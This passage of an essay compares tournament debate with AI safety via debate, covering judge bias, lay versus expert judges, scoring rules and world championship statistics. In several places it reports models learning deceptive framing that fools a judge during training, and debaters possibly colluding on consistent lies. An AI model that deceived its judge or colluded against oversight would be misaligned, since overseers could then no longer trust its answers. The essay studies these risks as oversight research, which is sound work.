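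The debates ran for three rounds. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was told to be objective and given none of the described personalities. In one version the debaters wrote at the same time, and in the other the second debater could read the first one's latest argument. The second debater won significantly more than half of these sequential debates in five of the six pairings of models. Kenton and colleagues saw no significant effect from taking turns, but they were measuring accuracy. A bias towards the last speaker favours the correct answer in some debates and the wrong one in others, so much of its effect on accuracy could cancel out.

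All four models also won more often when they argued for what they had earlier said they believed. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. But the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, may have shared the debaters' opinions. Many of the questions, such as whether a judge should take a bribe to let a defendant go, have an answer most people would accept. Across repeated debates on the same question, with different models on each side, Haiku chose the same answer about 85% of the time. The researchers accept that the model's own beliefs probably played a substantial part.

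Another of their results supports the same conclusion. They gave GPT-5 pairs of arguments written by the same model on the same question, one for the side that model believed and one against it. GPT-5 rated the arguments against the model's belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The researchers suggest that lying takes more effort and produces more elaborate arguments. The result is also consistent with the models arguing at least as well for the unpopular side and losing because the judge disagreed with it. Since these questions have no ground truth, the study can't show whether the verdicts were right.

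### Does winning with a lie teach lying?

The most serious objection to assigning sides in AI debate is that a model trained this way retains whatever behavior won, whereas Roosevelt's students could stop believing in the wrong side after the round. The common reply is that honesty wins at equilibrium, when neither debater can do better by changing strategy.

If lies usually lose, a debater that can choose its answer has a reason to switch to the truth. A debater assigned the wrong answer can't switch, so it does best by finding the most convincing falsehood available, even if it wins only one debate in ten. Irving and colleagues gave this as an advantage of letting systems choose, since no system is then rewarded for the specific task of fooling the judge.

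*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes training a model on assigned sides. A version of Claude 2 wrote arguments for both answers to a question about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Each argument was rewarded according to how strongly the judge preferred its answer, whether or not that answer was correct. In early runs, the model learned to open its case for the wrong answer by saying that the right one might seem correct "at first glance", and the judge strongly favored arguments that did this. Training the judge on the correct answers as well fixed the problem. After 50 steps of training, the judge's accuracy on new questions had risen from 73.1% to 77.7%, so it would still have rewarded the false argument in more than a fifth of debates.

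None of this proves that the model becomes less honest outside debates. It might learn to argue a side on request, as a barrister does, and still answer honestly when asked to. The Anthropic experiments didn't test this. A developer could also avoid relying on the debater's honesty by taking the judge's verdict as the answer, but then any lie that fools the judge carries over into the answer.

Letting debaters choose their side doesn't remove the danger either. The hope is that honesty wins by the end of training, but a lie that wins a debate before then earns the same reward as the truth. Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters when both are honest, but rejected the idea because the judge has no independent way to recognise honesty, so the two could collude on a consistent set of lies.

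### Paying debaters to concede

In ordinary debate, a debater who realises that she is wrong has little reason to say so. Conceding means a certain loss, while a bad argument might still work. Abram Demski proposed different payoffs in *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*. After each turn, the judge assesses the new argument as if nobody were going to answer it:

1. A debater who seems to defeat the previous argument earns 1 point.
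2. The opponent whose argument seems defeated loses 2 points.
3. A debater who concedes, or says something unconvincing, gets 0 for that turn.
4. The points add up over the debate, which may stop at random after any turn.

In Demski's example, someone finds $100 and asks what to do with it. One system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person may have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues instead. This convinces the judge. The first system wins the judge back by answering that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious to eat doughnuts. The second system then concedes. It can't recover the 2 points it has just lost, and it could lose 2 more by making another bad argument.

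The penalty has to be larger than the gain because the debate might stop before the opponent refutes a false objection. Suppose a false objection always convinces the judge at first, which earns the liar 1 point, and the opponent always refutes it if the debate continues. If the debate stops with probability p and the penalty is also 1 point, the liar's expected gain is 1 − (1 − p) = p, which is positive whenever there is any chance of stopping. With a penalty of 2 points, the expected gain is 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1, so lying loses points on average whenever the debate is more likely to continue than to stop.

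These figures assume that the opponent can always expose the lie. If she exposes it less than half the time, lying is again the better strategy. When the judge is easy to fool, an honest debater might also score better by conceding to a liar than by correcting him, because he may answer her true objection with a convincing but false reply, and she would then lose 2 points.

The payoffs also weaken the competition between the debaters. Every successful objection gives one side 1 point and takes 2 from the other, so together they lose a point. Two copies of a model maximizing their joint score would never object. The AI researcher Vojtěch Kovařík had already warned that departing from zero-sum rewards may discourage debaters from pointing out flaws. Demski accepts that the game can resemble a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by hurting the other but both do better if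 neither does. The judge couldn't easily detect this cooperation, because two honest debaters would also concede quickly.

Demski later added a note to the essay conceding that it doesn't give much of an argument for abandoning zero-sum scoring. If a dishonest debater can always find another convincing reply, the judge can't tell an honest outcome from a dishonest one, and changing the scoring won't fix that. But the essay does identify a real drawback of assigned sides. If developers had a tool that could detect deliberate lying inside a model, they could penalise every lie as long as both debaters were free to be honest. If one debater had to defend a wrong answer, the penalty would punish it for arguing its assigned side.

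### Tests, training and everyday use

Random assignment is clearly useful for measuring whether debate works. The experimenters know which side is wrong, every question gets a real debate, and neither side can pick out the easier questions. But the debater assigned the wrong answer has to make a real effort to defend it. Before training, Radhakrishnan worried that the model would refuse to argue for wrong answers, and earlier attempts at Anthropic had produced debaters that failed to engage with their opponents. Claude 2 did argue both sides, although in those experiments the debaters never saw each other's arguments. Carro and colleagues told their debaters that they weren't allowed to concede.

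A model that agrees to argue for a wrong answer may not argue as well as it could. Kenton and colleagues note that developers had trained all the models in their study to be honest, among other things, which may have handicapped the dishonest side. A weak dishonest debater makes debate look safer than it is. They suggest repeating the work with models trained only to be helpful. Experimenters should also include wrong answers that a model gives without being assigned them, since these seem to be harder for judges to catch.

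In training, it makes more sense to let the system that answers the question choose its answer and have a second system look for flaws. The 2026 experiments at Google DeepMind in which Bob criticised Alice's mathematics worked this way. For comparison, Kenton and colleagues trained a single model on the judge's approval with no critic, which is close to open consultancy. The judge's approval kept rising, but the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Training with a critic reduced this problem. These results count against Roger's hope that training a lone adviser to be convincing is enough, at least with that judge and those tasks. However, the critic is still assigned a side, and a critic that never gains by agreeing may attack correct solutions, as the MATS critics did.

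Once the systems are in use, developers could let two of them answer separately and hold a debate only when they disagree. To find errors that both systems make, developers should also pick some of the agreed answers at random and assign one system to attack them. Suppose the two systems agree on 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong, and the developers test 100. About 20 of those will be wrong. If the judge rejects half of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones, she will reject ten wrong answers and 12 right ones. Someone would then have to check those 22 answers by a slower method, but the ten errors found would show that the systems' agreement is much less reliable than it looks.

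## Should the judge be a layperson or an expert?

In tournament debate, an expert judge has a lot of judging experience but may know nothing about the subject of the debate. Experience can help her follow an argument closely enough to notice when a speaker dodges a question or draws a conclusion that the reasons don't support. It also teaches her the conventions of her circuit, such as how to treat a dropped argument and what the abbreviations mean. A physicist who has never watched a debate may know far more about nuclear fusion than a champion debater, who may know only what the speakers tell him.

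The judge in an AI debate is meant to know less about the subject than the debaters, because otherwise she could answer the question herself. So the choice between a lay judge and an expert mostly depends on whether skill at following arguments and familiarity with debating conventions help her find the truth.

### Why leagues disagree about lay judges

The National Educational Debate Association (NEDA), an American league, invites people from outside debating to judge its tournaments. NEDA complains in *Lay Judge Hints*, its handout for these guests, that tournaments had come to reward jargon, aggression, very fast speech and strategic manipulation of the issues, all of which would count against a speaker anywhere else. It wants guests to react as themselves, not as they imagine a debate coach would. It also wants them to vote against a team that is ahead on the arguments if that team was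 rude, spoke too fast to follow, used jargon in place of analysis, quoted authors without giving their qualifications or avoided the central issues.

Some of these rules would also help in AI debate. A debater that can't win with jargon has to make its argument in words the judge can assess, and a cited author's qualifications give the judge something to check. The rule against rudeness is less useful because a rude debater may be right, and training a dishonest debater under this rule would only teach it to be polite while lying.

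Public Forum, the high school format that Piotrowski writes about, began in 2002. Its organisers wanted the average citizen to be able to follow it, although students at the top level now speak faster and faster. According to *What do lay judges vote on*, a review of ballots by the coaching site DebateUS, lay judges in this format generally vote for the side they think is true, the better speakers or the better debaters. Voting for the side that seems true fits the aim of AI debate, but a judge who does so may have made up her mind before the round began. A judge who rewards good speaking is a worse choice, because language models write fluently whether or not they are right.

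The case for experienced judges comes from British Parliamentary debate. Block, in *Not a judgement call*, gives three reasons why lay judges can't do the job:

1. A judge has to take fast, detailed notes and remember which team made which point.
2. The rules are complicated and sometimes counterintuitive. For example, judges aren't supposed to discount an argument just because they think it is bad.
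3. Judging as the "ordinary reasonable voter", an imaginary person much like the voter of the world championships' manual, means setting aside one's own opinions, which takes continual effort. Real voters arrive with opinions, and on some motions most of them agree.

Much of this matters less in AI debate. The judge can reread a written transcript, and she doesn't have to divide the credit among four teams. A rule against discounting bad arguments would often do harm. Block's third reason is the most relevant, because a judge who can suspend her opinion long enough to hear the other side is more likely to correct a mistake. However, he is describing his own progress over seven years of judging, not measuring whether experienced judges are less biased.

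Bartanen is more favourable to lay judges in *The case for using nontraditional judges in forensic contests*. He cites a 1991 study by Cox and Honse, whose lay judges didn't differ substantially from trained ones, and two other studies that suggest even modest training brings lay verdicts closer to those of experienced judges. He also complains that such studies consider the judge only as a referee and ignore the judge's roles as teacher and guardian of the activity's standards. A bigger problem for AI debate is that the studies treat the experienced judges' verdicts as the standard.

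### Two panels in the same room

In the Monash Debating Review, Eric Barnes reported a 2014 experiment that directly compared lay and expert judges. It took place at the HWS Round Robin, an elite British Parliamentary tournament at Hobart and William Smith Colleges in New York State. Sixteen of the world's best teams took part, with about 16 highly regarded judges, 13 of whom had judged elimination rounds at the world championships. Each team met every other team once over five rounds, for a total of 20 preliminary debates.

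The researchers recruited 40 staff, faculty and academically strong students who had never taken part in competitive speaking. After about half an hour of instruction, they watched the debates in panels of three, alongside the expert panels. Each judge privately wrote down a ranking of the four teams. The lay panel then had 15 minutes in another room to agree on a ranking, while the experts deliberated as usual.

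The researchers measured the difference between two rankings by counting how many of the six possible pairs of teams the rankings put in opposite orders. For example, the rankings A, B, C, D and A, C, B, D differ by 1, while A, B, C, D and its reverse differ by 6. For a panel of three judges, the researchers added up the differences between each pair of judges, which gives a scale from 0 to 12.

| | Average initial disagreement within a panel (0–12) | Average change from a judge's first ranking to the panel's final one (0–6) |
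|---|---|---|
| Lay judges | 6.5 | 1.3 |
| Expert judges | 5.9 | 1.8 |
| Random rankings | 8.9 | – |

Experts agreed with each other only a little more than lay judges did, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. No expert panel began in complete agreement, and about 30% began with a disagreement of 8 or more. Experts also changed their rankings more than lay judges did during discussion, and that difference was significant. They might have learned more from each other, or they might have abandoned first impressions that were better.

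The final rankings of the lay and expert panels were fairly close. They were identical or differed on one pair of teams in 44% of cases, differed on two pairs in another 28%, and never differed on five or six. Lay panels differed from expert panels slightly less than individual experts on the same panel differed from one another. In the five rooms with two lay panels, the two differed on an average of only 0.8 pairs.

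Even so, lay panels would have changed who reached the final. Two of the four finalists would have finished eighth and ninth. The top team would have stayed first, and the second-placed team would have reached the final only on a tie-breaker. Over five rounds, a team's total differed by an average of 2.6 points between the two sets of judges, which is a lot when the average total was 7.5.

This was a small study of unusually good debaters. The lay judges were better educated than most people and were told to ignore their own opinions. The experts probably recognised the teams, whose reputations the lay judges didn't know. Still, the study suggests that bright newcomers who haven't learned the circuit's conventions can judge persuasiveness much as experts do.

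Agreement between the lay and expert judges can't show whether either group was good at finding the truth. The judges were deciding who was most persuasive, and there was no ground truth to check their rankings against. If the same false argument fooled both groups, their verdicts would still agree. Both groups also tended to favour the second opposition team, which speaks last, and to mark down the first government team, which speaks first. This may have been a bias, and it was stronger among lay judges. The same pattern appeared in seven years of results from the tournament and at the 2014 world championships, so some of the agreement between the panels may have come from a shared response to speaking order.

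### How good does a judge have to be?

A judge can get better answers from a debate than she could produce alone. As Irving and Askell explain in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, a strong judge can follow an argument she would never have thought of and check whether it is consistent with itself and with facts she can verify. A weak judge may accept misleading evidence because it suits her views, then reject a good explanation of why it is misleading. Irving and Askell therefore see debate as an amplifier that works only when the judge's ability is above some threshold.

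Training is one reason to expect a threshold. If two equally able debaters can choose their own answers and honesty wins 55% of the time, training will tend to make both of them more honest. If a slightly worse judge lets honesty win only 45% of the time, training will tend to make them better liars. A short test might not distinguish the two judges.

Irving and Askell also mention Condorcet's jury theorem, which puts the threshold for groups at 50% accuracy per judge. If each judge is right 60% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 65% of the time, and a majority of 11 is right 75% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and 25%.

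The threshold for debate is much less certain. Irving and Askell point out that it could vary widely from question to question, or the region between success and failure could be very large. One result from Kenton and colleagues looks more like a gradual decline than a sharp threshold. Their weakened judge, in debates where the proposer could reply, started out less reliable than the standard judge in debates without a reply, but then got worse at about the same rate during training. This result covers only two judges, though, and a threshold could lie below both.

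If there is a threshold, developers need judges above it. Irving and Askell hope to find or train "superjudges", like the "superforecasters" that the psychologist Philip Tetlock identified in his Good Judgment Project. Superforecasters were amateurs who predicted world events better than many professionals and continued to do so for years. They did even better in teams, and even brief training in probability improved ordinary forecasters' predictions one to two years later.

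The analogy to superforecasters is encouraging because they relied on methods that other people can learn. But a forecaster eventually finds out whether she was right, while AI debate is meant for questions that nobody can check independently. Irving and Askell therefore suggest starting with questions where the experimenters know the answer and the judge doesn't. They also ask whether good judging transfers from one subject to another, since a judge who is reliable only on the subjects tested would be little use.

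### Better judges were not enough

In 2019, Barnes and colleagues at OpenAI tried using better judges. They had first planned to show short written debates to many workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They would compare the workers' accuracy after reading a debate with their accuracy before reading anything and after reading a single explanation that might be right or wrong. But the workers hurried, and the team worried about the quality of their answers even if it screened for smart workers.

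The team switched to more capable judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when very smart, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. In one debate about a melting iceberg, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same if the ice varied in density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and replied with another question. The debaters asked so many questions that judges struggled to remember which ones he had answered.

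A dishonest debater could also divide a problem in a misleading way and then say only true things about each part. A judge who checks each claim will find nothing wrong. To catch the deception, she has to ask whether the problem was divided correctly, which is hard when the only alternative she has seen is a few objections from the other debater.

The team responded by changing the rules, aiming for judges to find the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with a debate. This work produced the structured rounds and cross-examination described earlier. If there is a threshold of judging ability, it therefore depends on the rules as well as the person. A judge who can't follow an argument that moves between claims might still follow one that has to stay on a single claim.

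### Does experience of debating help?

In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge debates based on four detective stories with known answers. One language model accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect, and the judge read only the debate. In most versions, one side used a rhetorical technique: extra length, professional-sounding jargon, logical fallacies or constant reference back to its opening facts.

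These techniques moved verdicts towards the side that used them by 8.6 percentage points on average. Estimates for individual techniques ranged from 7.1 to 11.1 points, with jargon at 7.2, but none was statistically significant. The researchers kept only versions that had swayed at least one of six model judges, so a typical long or jargon-filled argument might have less effect.

People who reported more experience judging or taking part in debates were no more accurate and no less susceptible to the techniques. Being familiar with a technique didn't help either. People who said they knew detective stories well did worse than those who didn't (42% correct against 58%), though this was one comparison among many and only just significant.

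This is weak evidence about serious tournament judges, because the participants came from an online recruitment site and rated their own experience. But it counts against choosing judges simply because they have debated before. It also gives NEDA some reason to be suspicious of jargon, but it doesn't show that NEDA's lay judges would resist jargon better.

Judges in this study were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. At the HWS tournament, the side that spoke last tended to do better. The new result may not be due to speaking order, because the same side always spoke first in any given story. With only four stories, the first speaker may just have had the more suspicious-looking suspect to accuse.

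The kind of evidence judges relied on is a better clue. In the story about a missing diamond necklace, 29 of the 34 people who relied mainly on physical evidence were right, compared with four of the 16 who relied on something else. Many of those 16 suspected a colonel because his large pockets could have held the necklace, and overlooked some heel marks. Physical evidence gave no advantage in another story, so this isn't a general rule. Still, asking what a piece of evidence rules out is more useful for a judge than recognising a fallacy by name.

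### People gained more than models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model judges on the same kind of debate. The questions were about ten scientific and technical developments, such as supersonic aircraft and controlled nuclear fusion. Judges chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people each judged one session.

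In the main version, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.61% with debate, which was statistically significant, and went from 51.25% to 48.75% with consultancy. These percentages imply groups of about 92 and 80 people, so the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance. The debate group also started below 50%, and would have improved to about 50% by flipping a coin. The result is encouraging, but 58% accuracy is far below OpenAI's target of 90%.

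The model judges in the table below had no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

People and GPT-5.2 improved significantly, and Gemma, a small open model, got significantly worse. The other changes were not statistically significant. When the researchers told models beforehand to hold a true or false belief about the topic, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly, while Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash barely changed.

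People gained the most but still did much worse than most of the models, which had probably learned the facts in training. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. This fits Elasky and colleagues' work on weak model judges, where debate helped only if the debaters could classify the answers better than the judge could.

Gemma's result is the most useful for separating subject knowledge from judging skill. Gemma began with far more right answers than the human judges, then lost a third of its right answers while the humans improved. Knowing the answer evidently didn't protect it from a persuasive argument for the wrong one. So if there is a threshold, testing what a judge already knows won't show which side of it the judge is on.

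Carro and colleagues also tested whether the benefit of a debate carries over to related questions. For example, some people read a debate about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, then answered a question about an aircraft accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.56% on the first question to 58.43% on the second. The researchers think the benefit probably carried over, because the second figure was close to the final one in the main version of the experiment. But 58.43% wasn't significantly better than guessing, and the plausible range was 49% to 67%. Even a clear result would show only that people had learned something about supersonic aircraft, whereas Irving and Askell need to know whether someone who judges well on aircraft will also judge well on medicine.

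### Several judges instead of one

Tournaments use panels of judges for important rounds, and developers could do the same. The open problems in *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute, include whether it helps to pool several people's judgements, give more weight to confident ones, or let people discuss a case first.

In early results from Carro and colleagues, combining people's separate verdicts by majority vote gave groups an accuracy of 43.1% before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting the votes by confidence gave 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards. When the researchers pooled individual verdicts from two versions of the experiment, about 61% were right, compared with 74% among people with a confidence of at least 75 out of 100. Liu and colleagues found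 the opposite, with their most confident judges right less than half the time, so developers would have to check whether confidence predicts accuracy for each kind of question.

Discussion did more harm when the judges were copies of one model. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. Panels of seven judges drawn from different models and given different personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Condorcet's calculation depends on judges making mistakes independently, but copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

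### Which expertise to look for

A truth-seeking judge mainly needs to follow an argument well. She should keep a debater to the question, notice when true statements don't add up to the conclusion, and tell what the evidence rules out. She also needs enough subject knowledge to check the last small step of the argument, such as whether 7 divides 91. More knowledge is welcome, although Irving and Askell cite evidence that expert political forecasters can do worse than non-experts. She can learn any conventions she needs from a page of instructions.

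Developers should choose judges by their record on many debates with known answers. Suppose 90 of 100 candidates are right 60% of the time and the other ten are right 80% of the time. If each candidate judges ten debates and the pass mark is eight correct, about 15 of the weaker judges will pass and only seven of the stronger ones. With 100 debates and a pass mark of 72, nearly all the stronger judges will pass and only about one of the weaker ones. At ten minutes a debate, the longer test takes each candidate about 17 hours. The debaters in the test must also try hard to win, because a judge who does well against clumsy liars may do badly against skilled ones.

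Experienced tournament judges would be sensible to test first. They have practice tracking long arguments and voting for a side they disagree with. But they would have to stop treating every unanswered claim as true, and some may find that harder than a beginner would.

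## Do tournament results show that truth has the advantage?

The world championships alone produce hundreds of verdicts a year. If the side that is right usually beats an equally able opponent, as Irving and colleagues hope, that advantage should be visible somewhere in the results.

To test whether truth has the advantage, a researcher would need questions whose right answers she knows independently of the debates, and sides assigned without regard to skill. The debaters should also know more about the question than the judge does, as AI debaters would. Tournaments meet the condition on assigning sides but do poorly on the others. A British Parliamentary team with fifteen minutes to prepare and no internet may have no idea whether its side is right. Asking the debaters afterwards wouldn't help much, because their beliefs shift towards whichever side they were given.

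### Truth and skill

A simple model shows what the results could reveal if someone had the answers:

chance that the true side wins = 1 / (1 + exp(−(t + s)))

Here t is the truth advantage, s is the skill gap in the true side's favour, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The formula belongs to the Bradley–Terry–Luce family, which people use to rate sports teams, students' work and game-playing bots (*Stretching the Effectiveness of MLE from Accuracy to Bias for Pairwise Comparisons*, 2020). The table gives the true side's chance of winning.

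| Truth advantage | Opponents ahead by 1 | Equal skill | True side ahead by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0 | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| t = 0.4 | 35% | 60% | 80% |
| t = 1 | 50% | 73% | 88% |

When t is 0.4, the team defending the truth wins about 60% of debates against an equal team but only 35% against a team that is ahead by 1. Someone who watched a few debates in which the stronger team was wrong could easily conclude that defending the truth is a disadvantage.

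Assigning sides at random solves this problem. Over many debates, the stronger team defends the truth about as often as the falsehood. If one team is always ahead by 1 and t is 0.4, the true side wins 80% of the debates in which the stronger team defends it and 35% of the others, or about 58% overall. A researcher who knew the right answers would need about 200 debates to have a good chance of telling a 60% win rate from a coin toss. The debates should cover many questions, because on any single question the true side might win for some unrelated reason.

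The model crudely treats the truth advantage, t, as fixed regardless of how good the debaters are. But a novice may never find the argument that makes a true position convincing, and an expert may be much better at hiding the flaw in a false one. Whether t rises or falls as both sides improve matters a great deal for AI debate. Skill is also hard to measure separately because a team's rating comes from judges' verdicts. A team that has learned to exploit judges will have a high rating, which the model will treat as skill.

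### Motions that either side can win

Most tournament motions have no agreed right answer. At the 2023 world championships, students debated whether governments should favour renters over home owners, and whether an average person should prefer to be immortal. Some policy motions may have right answers, but nobody has a list of them to check the verdicts against.

Organisers also try to avoid questions on which the truth would have an obvious advantage. According to the manual of the World Universities Debating Championships, they should ask whether each motion is equally winnable for both sides. If one side has a powerful argument, they should not only count each side's arguments but also check that the other side could find a reply in the time it has and explain it without much trouble.

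This is sensible for a competition, but it makes the results poor evidence of whether truth has an advantage. Someone who studied only boxing matches within a single weight class might likewise conclude that weight made no difference.

The manual also warns against two kinds of motion that would be interesting for AI debate. The first kind is balanced for novices but heavily favours one side among experienced debaters. This could happen because truth's advantage grows with skill, or because experts have learned to defend a false position well. On the second kind, one side looks hopeless unless it spots a crucial fact or argument that isn't obvious. Alice's passport objection in the holiday debate is an example of the kind of argument that AI debate is meant to bring to light.

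American leagues set fewer topics and have teams argue both sides of each. NCFCA's *Team Policy Debate Judge Reminders and FAQs* explains that alternating helps students learn that "there are reasonable arguments for both sides of most policy proposals". This is probably true of the proposals that leagues choose, but a judge who heard the best arguments might still find one side more convincing.

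### Win rates at the world championships

WUDC's *Motion Statistics* (2023) gives the average points for each position over nine preliminary rounds of 64 debates each. A team's points equal the number of teams it beat, so the averages show how often government teams ranked above opposition teams. The last column below gives this percentage, and 50% would mean neither side did better.

| Motion, in brief | Government average | Opposition average | Government ranked above opposition |
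|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping a player from a World Cup squad helps the team | 1.26 | 1.74 | 38% |
| Better to see quality in art as subjective | 1.63 | 1.37 | 57% |
| A common currency for the Pacific Alliance | 1.31 | 1.69 | 41% |
| Housing policy should favour renters | 1.57 | 1.43 | 54% |
| Support the rise of data journalism | 1.38 | 1.62 | 44% |
| Prefer dominant parties to lose power in divided developing countries | 1.48 | 1.52 | 49% |
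| Friendlier ties with China are in Taiwan's interests | 1.08 | 1.92 | 29% |
| Prefer to be immortal | 1.31 | 1.69 | 41% |
| International intellectual property law does more harm than good | 1.55 | 1.45 | 53% |

If the rankings were random, government teams would rank above opposition teams between 42% and 58% of the time on about 19 motions in 20. The rate was below that range on four of these nine motions and above it on none. Over all 576 debates it was 45%, which is too far below 50% to be explained by luck.

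So some sides are easier to win from. But opening teams averaged 1.61 points and closing teams 1.39, a slightly larger gap than the one between opposition (1.60) and government (1.40). Truth can't explain the gap between opening and closing teams, since each pair has one team on each side of the motion. In the World Cup debates, the opening opposition averaged 2.22 points and the closing opposition 1.27, though both defended the same answer.

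Speaking order is one possible cause, though its effects aren't consistent. In Eric Barnes's comparison of lay and experienced judges, both groups tended to favour the closing opposition, which speaks last. But at the 2023 championships the closing opposition averaged 1.45 points, slightly below average, and the opening opposition did best with 1.75. Perhaps the opening teams had used up the good arguments before the closing teams spoke, which the manual also tells organisers to guard against.

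The Taiwan motion looks most like a victory for truth. Speaking order was the same for every motion, so it can't explain why this one was so much more lopsided than the others. If we treat each comparison between a government and an opposition team as a separate debate, 29% corresponds to an advantage of about 0.9 for the opposition in the model.

But that 0.9 includes everything that made opposing the motion easier. Let b stand for whatever helped the opposition apart from the truth, such as more vivid examples or sympathetic judges. If the opposition was right, t + b = 0.9. If it was wrong, the truth counted against it, so b − t = 0.9. For any value of t, some value of b fits the results equally well, so we can't infer t from the win rate without knowing which side was right and how large b was.

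Judges' politics could contribute to b. *The "dirty slate"*, a 2005 Texas Tech thesis, examined results from parliamentary debate tournaments and surveyed people about bias, and both parts pointed to political bias in judging. Debaters have worried about this too. In the Monash Debating Review (2009), Eusebius McKaiser wrote about the fate of conservative arguments in what he called "a liberal debate universe". Judges who favoured liberal positions would produce lopsided results on many motions, whether or not those positions were correct.

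### Vetoes and other formats

Some two-team debate tournaments announce several motions per round and let each team veto one. The vetoes roughly indicate which side teams expected to be harder. Malaysia UADC's *Motion Statistics* (2023), from an Asian university championship, includes a motion that schools in developing countries should focus on precolonial history rather than anticolonial resistance. Government teams vetoed it 24 times and opposition teams eight times. In the rooms that debated it, the opposition won 14 times and the government eight. On another motion, about the media's romantic picture of Asian students at Western universities, the vetoes were almost even (22 to 20), but the opposition won 13 of 18 debates.

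Australs' *Motion Statistics* (2018), from the Australasian championships, shows at least one case where the teams' expectations were wrong. On a proposal to ban trash talking in combat sports, negative teams used 24 vetoes and affirmative teams used ten, yet the negative won eight of the 13 debates. With so few debates, chance could easily explain this. Even a balanced motion would produce a split of 9–4 or wider in more than a quarter of sets of 13. Vetoes also remove many of the debates that one team expected to lose, so the remaining results come from a sample filtered first by the organisers and then by the competitors.

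Lincoln-Douglas, an American format with one debater on each side, has attracted more statistical work. UNLV reports that Craig Hennigan and Dillon Brouwer assembled twelve years of college results to test for side bias, both overall and by topic. For *LD Debate Side Bias Analysis*, the programmer inventshah wrote software that collects results from the web and runs similar tests. Such work helps coaches, as well as organisers who want fair topics, but it needs large samples. One high school judge's public record, for example, shows 73 wins for the negative and 62 for the affirmative, a gap that fair coin tosses would equal or exceed more than a third of the time.

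For policy debate, the National Debate Tournament's *Results Summaries 1947-2019* records sides and votes in elimination rounds. In the first final, in 1947, the negative won by three votes to two on whether labour should have a direct share in managing industry, but that vote doesn't settle the question. Adding up every final since then would give a side bias for policy debate as a whole, which would still include the same unknown b.

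### What former competitors say

Tournament results show little about whether truth has the advantage, so the experience of people who have competed and judged is worth considering, though it is anecdotal. David Africa and Ethan Elasky, whose replies to the proposal to borrow from policy debate were discussed earlier, both think we can learn more from tournaments about how debate fails than about its promise.

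Africa won what he calls the biggest debating tournament in the world, and chaired the judges of its open final the following year. He says that once judges reward a phrase such as "structural reasons", it spreads among debaters, who use it even when they have no such reasons to give. They also talk very fast if judges reward that. He expects training against a judge to affect AI systems similarly, and says he has seen something like it in a few experiments of his own.

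Elasky competed in Lincoln-Douglas and practised in the college policy style. He thinks the formats under the most pressure to win have changed the most. Policy and Lincoln-Douglas debate now have hardly any fixed rules beyond two sides, the speech times and a resolution announced in advance, and debaters often don't discuss the resolution. He found policy debate much more fun than debating for lay audiences, but he doubts that further study of tournament formats will help much in designing AI debate.

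Both complaints go back to at least 2003, when Jason Baldwin described the same decline in *Rostrum*, a magazine for high school debate. Baldwin had won several national Lincoln-Douglas titles in the early 1990s and gone on to coach. He wrote that hardly anything said in a typical elimination round was still a clear claim about whether the resolution was true. Debaters read out lists of trivial objections in the hope that an opponent would run out of time, or defined the resolution so oddly that it was hard to oppose. They also built long chains of cause and effect, with each step stated too briefly for anyone to examine. After reading a piece of evidence hurriedly once, they often referred to it only by the author's surname, and judges accepted the surname as a reason to vote.

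Baldwin's explanation is more useful than the complaint. Students used the tactics that won, and coaches had handed much of the judging to recent debaters who enjoyed the latest tactics. At large tournaments, teams could also rank judges and strike some from their rounds, so a judge who objected to a fashionable tactic might not get to judge the teams using it. Baldwin knew of one critic of the trend, a former winner of a big Texas tournament, whom the teams struck from every panel on the tournament's last day.

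Debaters adapt to judges, but they also influence who judges them. Debaters who win under a convention become the next judges, and current debaters choose among them. An AI developer could recreate this loop by training a model judge on the verdicts of judges who had already adapted to the debaters. It would be safer to keep checking judges against questions with known answers and never let debaters choose their judges.

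### How far the formats have drifted

The National Debate Tournament's *NDT Book 2020* (2020) gives a more sympathetic account of the change in college policy debate. It says that during the 2010s, policy debate sometimes felt like two different activities. Some teams argued about traditional policy questions, while others turned to identity and political engagement and challenged the idea of debating policy at all. Emporia State won the tournament in 2013 and Rutgers-Newark in 2017 without arguing in the traditional policy style. But Georgetown won in 2012 and 2014 with arguments that would have suited earlier decades, so the older style could still win.

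The drift has continued. Eli Turner-Louis and Jeremiah Cohn of Binghamton University won the 2025 national title on a topic about using market instruments to cut carbon emissions. Turner-Louis says a big part of her strategies is "more personal narrative" rather than evidence in the traditional sense. Such a narrative may be true and relevant, but an opponent usually can't check it, which would be a serious drawback in AI debate.

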